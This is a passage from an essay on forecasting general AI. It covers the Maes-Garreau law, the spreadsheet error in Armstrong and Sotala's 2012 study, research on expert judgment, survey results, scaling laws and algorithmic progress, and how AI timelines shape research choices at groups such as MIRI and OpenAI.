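Another cynical theory is that people predict general AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine tells the theory's history in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had colleagues who hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. The dates matched, but she didn't keep the data.

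Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. He still proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version, in which the predicted date falls close to the predictor's death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected death. Chance would produce the same share if the dates were spread evenly over 50 years, since an 11-year window covers 22% of that period.

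AI Impacts tested the law in another way. If it were true, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of about 20. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that Maes may still have been right about mind copying, which, unlike human-level AI, would save the predictor's life directly. These tests are evidence against one form of wishful thinking, but people can be too optimistic about AI for reasons other than hoping it will keep them alive.

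### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In its data, 21 of 62 supposed experts (34%) and 13 of 33 supposed non-experts (39%) had predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that expertise added nothing.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had eight columns for how people had arrived at their predictions, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have meant either that an expert had given no reasons beyond intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Armstrong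 and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

The expert and non-expert groups therefore overlapped and included misclassified people. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then repeated part of the analysis using four groups from AI Impacts' version of the data. One group, "AGI researchers", consisted of people who worked specifically on general AI.

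| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though the samples are small, with fewer than ten "others". The claim that experts and non-experts predict alike no longer has support. The difference doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, because they may differ from other people in temperament as well as knowledge.

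The other main findings did not depend on the misread column. Predictors still disagreed by decades and favoured dates about 20 years away, and the data still did not support the Maes-Garreau law. But the preference for 20 years now looks more like a habit of AGI researchers and futurists than of predictors in general. Neither the paper nor *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's 2012 blog post about the same data, includes a correction, and later writers still repeat the mistaken result.

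### How large the selection effects are

AI Impacts had cleaned the data before comparing the groups. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. It also removed some that had entered the database in a biased way. In one case, people had said whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and the database had recorded only the "within 70 years" answers. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* also mentions a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil, who bet that one would, counted as having made a prediction, but his opponent did not.

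For each statement, AI Impacts then worked out the first year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. These are the median years:

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | None | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 |
| All | 2024 | 2042 |

The figures before 2000 come from only 18 people, and the AI researchers among them mostly wrote much earlier than the futurists. Since 2000, the median AGI researcher has been 18 years more optimistic than the median for other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups but at least 60 years between the least optimistic.

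The gap of roughly two decades fits the suspicion that optimists are more likely to enter the field, but AGI researchers might also know something that the others don't. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* therefore treats the gap as a likely upper limit on the bias. The bias matters because AGI researchers were a small part of the field but made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, and about 40% of the surveys AI Impacts had found were aimed at them.

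The bias towards publishing early dates should be weaker in surveys, because answering a questionnaire takes only a few minutes. AI Impacts estimated the size of this bias by comparing survey answers with public statements. For AGI researchers, the median date was 2033 in public statements, 2040 in the AGI-09 survey and 2031 in a set of interviews. For other AI researchers, it was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in the same interviews. Across seven comparisons, the survey dates ranged from about the same as the public dates to two decades later, and AI Impacts guessed that the bias made the median published date less than a decade too early.

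That guess may be too low. A person who says "we will have AI by 2050" may expect it in 2035, so the years taken from public statements can be later than the speakers' medians. Survey participants usually gave their medians directly.

Anyone who corrected for these effects in 2015 would have moved the AGI researchers' date to the 2050s. This would have improved the forecast only if the researchers were too optimistic. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s, their original date will have been about right and the correction will have added 20 years of error. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* discusses a similar problem with the heads of AI companies, who are selected for optimism and need to raise money, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

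### Why expert judgment should be poor here

Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust the dates, one that came from psychologists' research on expert judgment and was unaffected by the spreadsheet error. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn those clues.

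Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many cases. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because share prices already reflect any useful public information. Confidence is a poor way to tell the two kinds of expert apart, since people feel confident when their evidence tells a consistent story, even if it is weak.

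Armstrong and Sotala listed ten features of tasks that experts tend to do well, including repetition, quick feedback and agreement among experts about what they are looking at. They thought that predicting AI clearly had only one of the ten, the expectation of some errors. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while an AI researcher who makes 20-year forecasts one after another gets two results in a 40-year career.

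Skill at building AI may not help much with predicting its progress either. Kahneman and Klein found that professionals are often expert in only part of their work. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports a much larger survey, likewise cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

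Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasts deserved more trust when researchers broke the problem into parts, or made predictions about the next few years and checked them. The kind of work that remains also matters, because people can estimate fairly well how long a known job will take someone else, but it is much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. Forecasts based on hardware trends often assume that building general AI is a known job.

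The best-known evidence on experts in a field with poor feedback comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over almost 20 years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on how well they distinguished events that happened from those that did not.

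According to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Simple statistical models beat the experts. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that such forecasting is impossible. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, another review, is milder, saying that experts did badly but other people did worse.

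Tetlock found that experts who disliked leaving questions open made worse forecasts than those who tolerated uncertainty. They were especially likely to exaggerate their skill at long-range forecasts in their own field and to resist admitting mistakes. Many believers in a shortcut to general AI sound like this, though Tetlock did not study AI researchers.

Tetlock himself warned against reading too much into the study. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that he had promised the experts anonymity and gave them no prize for doing well. In a later tournament for the US intelligence community, his team recruited volunteers, trained them and put the top 2% into teams of "superforecasters", who did just as well the following year. The project's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do. Good forecasting is therefore possible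 in politics, at least on questions whose answers are known within a year or two. The tournament gave people the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential, so it doesn't show that anyone can forecast general AI decades ahead.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Asking several groups the same question made sense because published predictions had problems. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. This definition is close to general AI, but it includes manual jobs and doesn't require every profession. The last three columns give the median answers.

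| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
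| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group was again the most optimistic, but by only about ten years. Its members were also the most willing to reply and supplied 42% of the answers, which helps explain why the combined median is 2040 when the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The figures leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% question. Including them would make the dates in the last column later.

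People who thought the question was silly may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did. Their dates were mostly earlier than those of the original respondents, but three answers are far too few to rule out a bias.

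Individual answers varied so much that the mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, while the median was 2040. With that much disagreement, most of the dates must be wrong, but the median could still be right. Suppose five people predict general AI in 2025, 2030, 2045, 2070 and 2150. If it arrives in 2045, four of them are wrong by at least 15 years, yet the median is exactly right because they err in both directions. The median will be wrong if most people err in the same direction, as they would if optimists were more likely to be asked or to reply.

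Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most, and people could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, while 32.5% chose a method that nobody had yet discovered. The approaches people chose had no clear relation to the dates they gave.

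## 2012–2026: scale as a shortcut and its effect on research agendas

When Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, the best evidence for neural networks was very recent. In autumn 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, AlexNet, failed to include the right category among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

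AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s. The Toronto team gave it 60 million adjustable weights, or parameters, and trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for about six days on two video-game graphics cards. They added some new techniques but wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster cards and bigger datasets. Other researchers bought more cards instead of waiting. The AI laboratory OpenAI calculated that the largest training run of 2017 used about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

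### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, generalized from such results in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress stalls, and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually wins. The lesson is bitter because the winning method doesn't use the knowledge researchers spent years working out. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

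His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly by searching deeply, while many researchers were still trying to give programs a human understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical systems such as Sphinx outperformed programs that relied on hand-entered knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton chose his four examples knowing that all of them had succeeded. The General Problem Solver was also a general method that relied on search, but a much faster computer would not have overcome the combinatorial explosion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). People had designed networks like AlexNet to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks did not have to learn this for each position. Brooks thought researchers still needed ingenuity,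 but now applied it to designing networks and labelling data.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen described a bolder belief than Sutton's lesson, which gives no date and does not single out a route to general AI. According to this belief, once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can train ever larger versions and more intelligent behaviour will follow. Scaling would then be a shortcut in the full sense, because computation, data and parameters would replace most of the remaining research. Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked the same hope when they planned Cyc.

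### The power law

The hypothesis persuaded many people because it came with a formula. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its average loss is 1.39 if it always gives the actual next token a 25% chance, and 0.69 if it always gives it a 50% chance.

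Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes for OpenAI and reported the results in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When they divided the computation well between model size and training text, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the amount of computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, wherever one starts. For a model with a loss of 3, the law gives these figures:

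| Computation | Loss multiplied by | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The returns to scale diminished steeply, since halving a language model's loss took about a million times the computation, but they were predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude without levelling off, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. A laboratory could therefore estimate how well its next model would predict text before paying to train it, which no earlier shortcut had allowed.

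OpenAI had already begun to act on this belief. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often perform a new task when given a few examples in the prompt.

The 2020 paper was wrong about how to divide computation between model size and training text. Training takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best balance, and published their answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

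| With ten times the computation | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from 2020 | 5.5 times as many | 1.8 times as much |
| Advice from 2022 | 3.2 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Their formula separates the effects of size and text. With N parameters and D tokens, it is:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first term is a floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms show what a model loses by being too small and by having read too little. DeepMind compared its existing model Gopher with a new one, Chinchilla, that used about the same computation:

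| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from lack of text | Total with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions on which Gopher scored 60%. It did better because DeepMind had improved its method and used the same computation more efficiently. For two years before Chinchilla, several laboratories had built models that were too large for the text they trained them on. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that DeepMind had fitted the constants in its formula badly, but their corrected version supported much the same advice.

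### Which abilities a given loss brings

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token. This helps forecast general AI only if people also know what a model with a given loss will be able to do. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but said in its technical report (2023) that some abilities remained hard to predict.

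In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures these losses on the company's own computer code, so they can't be compared with the figures above.

| Loss | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
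| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. Someone who knew the whole curve in 2020 would still have had to guess when a model would prove important theorems.

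Some of the surprise comes from how people score tests. Suppose a multiplication counts as correct only if all ten digits of the answer are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time then scores only 11%, while one that gets each digit right 95% of the time scores 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly although the underlying skill improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps are of this kind. Their argument helps to forecast multiplication, but nobody has a list of the smaller skills needed for a task such as founding a company, or knows how reliable each must be.

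A model can also gain abilities while its loss stays the same. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

The loss describes a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI then trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates only the minimum a model can do.

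### How much of the progress came from scale

Belief in scaling has a better record than belief in any earlier shortcut. Language models went from writing coherent paragraphs in 2019 to producing new mathematics in 2026, and they learned common sense from text without anyone typing it in. Sceptics repeatedly announced that the approach had reached its limit. Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In December 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

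Pretraining slowed down for a while, then sped up. In OpenAI's data, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes these figures as confirmation of the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

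The cause of the change is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. Pachocki similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent AI's own contributions. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. On the first two accounts, the slowdown reflected what one company had managed to build, not a limit of scaling.

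During the slowdown, models improved mainly through new training methods. In an early example from 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgments of which answers were better. People preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had a larger effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models such as o1 arrived at roughly the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and credits reasoning models.

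*nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that the 2024 speed-up was largely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, which could mean that the two companies began using the same method at different times. If so, a steady industry-wide curve would hide separate jumps, each of which depended on someone making a new method work.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* measured this for image recognition. From 2012, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* (2020). In translation, the transformer outperformed a leading design from three years earlier with 61 times less computation.

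*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but found that growth in computation had contributed more to progress than better methods had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that uses 10²⁶ operations performs as well as one that uses 3.6 × 10²⁷ with the methods of two years earlier.

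Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The claim is striking because Kaplan was a lead author of the original scaling laws and has no obvious reason to play them down. It also counts against the strict form of the shortcut, in which developers keep the same method and only add resources.

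Scale and method are hard to separate, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements in method help only large models. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that had never scaled up would hardly have noticed the improvement, so crediting it wholly to scale or to method would be arbitrary.

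Researchers also need computation to test ideas for better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) responds to a METR estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. In this model, doubling the researchers alone multiplies progress by 1.46, doubling the computation alone by 1.37, and doubling both by 2. The exponents are assumptions, but Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

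Sutton's lesson therefore held up better in this period than the scaling hypothesis. Reinforcement learning is the kind of method he recommended, a general one that improves with computation, and using it went beyond scaling up the methods that had produced GPT-3. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized language models for learning by imitating people and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them.

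### Narrower research

A successful shortcut draws researchers away from other ideas. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure this in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* by analysing the topics of AI papers posted online. They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing in the preceding years, even though the field was expanding quickly. Work involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic work and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computation, and worked less on other methods, social consequences and uses such as health care.

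The data show a levelling-off, which is weaker than the narrowing in the paper's title, and they end before ChatGPT. But academics have been under strong pressure. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. A university group that cannot afford to train such a model has to study someone else's model or choose a different problem.

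In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, suggested that chance had helped decide which ideas attracted people. She describes ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. Neural networks did badly for decades on ordinary processors, which do a few calculations at a time. Video games then created a market for chips that do thousands at once, and these happened to suit neural networks. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

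Sutton's supporters can reply that running well on cheap hardware is a merit, since a method nobody can afford to run is of little use. That is a good reason to use neural networks now, but it doesn't answer Hooker's worry about the future. Companies now design chips around today's networks, so a new idea that needs a different kind of chip is at a greater disadvantage each year, and nobody can count the good ideas that failed for this reason.

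François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that tests how well machines handle unfamiliar problems. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years. He said its success had led laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

Chollet was right about publishing. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omits the model's size, training data and training method, all of which Google's researchers had described for the transformer in 2017. His estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay is a guess, because nobody can observe what the same people would have discovered otherwise, or how many of them would have worked on AI at all without the excitement over language models. Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's puzzles, on which GPT-4o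 had scored about 5%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and argued that scaling alone had not produced it. o3 came from a company that worked mainly on language models, which suggests that the focus on them had left some room for new ideas.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that concentrating on the most promising approach can be sensible for each researcher and still bad for the field. Suppose that exactly one of several approaches will work, that the favourite has a 60% chance of being the one, and that a rival has a 10% chance. Each of 1,000 researchers might prefer the favourite. But if 900 people can develop it about as well as 1,000, moving 100 to the rival raises the field's chance of success from 60% to nearly 70%. The argument supports some diversity but doesn't establish how much, and the gain disappears if the favourite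 needs all 1,000. In AI the favourite is scaling up current methods, and most of the researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed for a 2025 report doubted that this would be enough for general AI.

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal as well as to how researchers pursue it. They argue that the goal makes it harder to choose good projects, and describe six traps. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term for different things and don't notice that they disagree. Another, the "goal lottery", extends Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery to goals that win because of money and circumstance. A third is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers put off deciding what a system is for because a general one will supposedly do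 everything. They want researchers to set specific and more varied goals.

AlphaFold supports their case. DeepMind built it to predict the shapes of proteins, which gave its developers a clear test of success, and it won two of them a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The main counterargument is that general systems have often outperformed specialised ones on the tasks the specialised ones were built for. Nobody designed GPT-3 to translate or write code, yet it could do some of both, and its successors replaced many separate programs for language tasks. A researcher pursuing a specific goal in 2018 might have built a better sentiment classifier, which GPT-3 would soon have made unnecessary. Vague goals are also less harmful when people check progress with specific tests. The objection to vague goals is stronger when applied to claims about dates, because an organisation can announce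 that general AI is near without saying what would count as general AI.

### How a timeline changes the choice of project

As the sentiment classifier illustrates, a person who expects general AI soon has reason to avoid any project that general AI would overtake. A ten-year project might have no value until it is finished, and none at all if general AI arrives first. An 80% chance of general AI within ten years would then cut the project's expected value by 80%, and a 10% chance would cut it by 10%. Shorter projects lose less value, as the next table shows, assuming that general AI, if it has not yet arrived, is equally likely to arrive in each year.

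| Length of project | Value kept if the ten-year chance is 80% | Value kept if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% | 99% |
| 3 years | 62% | 97% |
| 5 years | 45% | 95% |
| 10 years | 20% | 90% |

To be the better choice, a ten-year project has to be more than four times as valuable as a one-year project on the early timeline, but only 10% more valuable on the late one. Two researchers who agree about the merits of every project can therefore choose very different careers because they disagree about when general AI will arrive.

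The assumption that general AI makes unfinished work worthless is often too strong. An AI system might finish a half-built theory faster than it could build one from scratch. If an overtaken project keeps 30% of its value, the ten-year project keeps 44% on the early timeline instead of 20%. Some work, such as preparing laws or safety tests for general AI, is valuable only if it is ready before general AI arrives, so an early date makes it more urgent.

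OpenAI's charter of April 2018 ties one of the company's commitments to an AI timeline. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and assist it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is a median forecast of under two years. The charter doesn't specify who makes the forecast. OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and its staff and investors would have strong reasons not to.

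Safety researchers have also changed their plans because of timelines. The Singularity Institute, which in 2001 had hoped to build a superhuman AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and spent years on the mathematics of making such a system safe. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy work and public communication now took priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that researchers could learn to control smarter-than-human AI quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt the development of such AI. It parted with its mathematical foundations team the same year.

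The timeline was only one reason for MIRI's move from research to campaigning for a treaty. MIRI had already said in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, and a group with a promising theory might have kept going even if it expected general AI soon. But the move follows the reasoning in the table, because work that might need decades loses most of its value if only a few years are left, while a campaign for a treaty could succeed sooner.

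In July 2023 OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and gave a new team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. The team planned to build an automated safety researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a huge amount of computation. They chose this shortcut partly because they thought ordinary safety research would take too long. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

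### The cost of a wrong date

The cost of planning for the wrong date depends on what else people could have done. Suppose a safety group can either spend ten years on a theory worth 100 points or complete five two-year projects in a row, each worth 15. The same assumptions as before give these expected values:

| Plan | Ten-year chance of general AI is 80% | Ten-year chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
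| One ten-year theory | 20 | 90 |
| Five two-year projects | 32 | 70 |

A group loses 20 points if it wrongly believes in the early timeline and so chooses the short projects, and 12 if it wrongly believes in the late timeline and so chooses the theory. If each short project were worth 18 points instead of 15, the losses would be about 5 and 18, so which mistake is worse depends on how much the short projects are worth.

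People who act on a date for general AI that is too early can do lasting damage to a field. They may leave no one trained in slow subjects, give up careers they cannot easily resume, and lose funders' trust when the date passes, as happened after some of the promises of the 1980s. If MIRI's fears are decades premature, it gave up theoretical work that few other groups were doing. People who act on a date that is too late may have nothing ready when general AI arrives. They might finish an excellent theory of AI safety five years after it was needed, and that error could be impossible to correct.

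Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a range of dates and decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Their suggested triggers include AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. A research group could similarly divide a ten-year project into stages that each produce a usable result. But some mathematical theories are of no use until they are complete, and a group that wants to develop one still has to choose a date to plan around.

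## 2016–2026: surveys and forecasting panels checked against events

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines three times, on a much larger scale than Müller and Bostrom did. Other organisations have set up forecasting tournaments and panels that include some questions with short deadlines, so some forecasts can now be checked against events.

### The AI Impacts surveys

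AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the third, which drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than general AI because machines must also do physical tasks and cost less than human workers. Another question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

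| Survey | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,270 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts calculated these dates by turning each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaging the curves and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the median respondent's answers. If three people put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, even though two of them put it below 50%.

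The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Expected dates for the 32 smaller steps included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents evidently did not base their date for high-level machine intelligence on their dates for the steps towards it.

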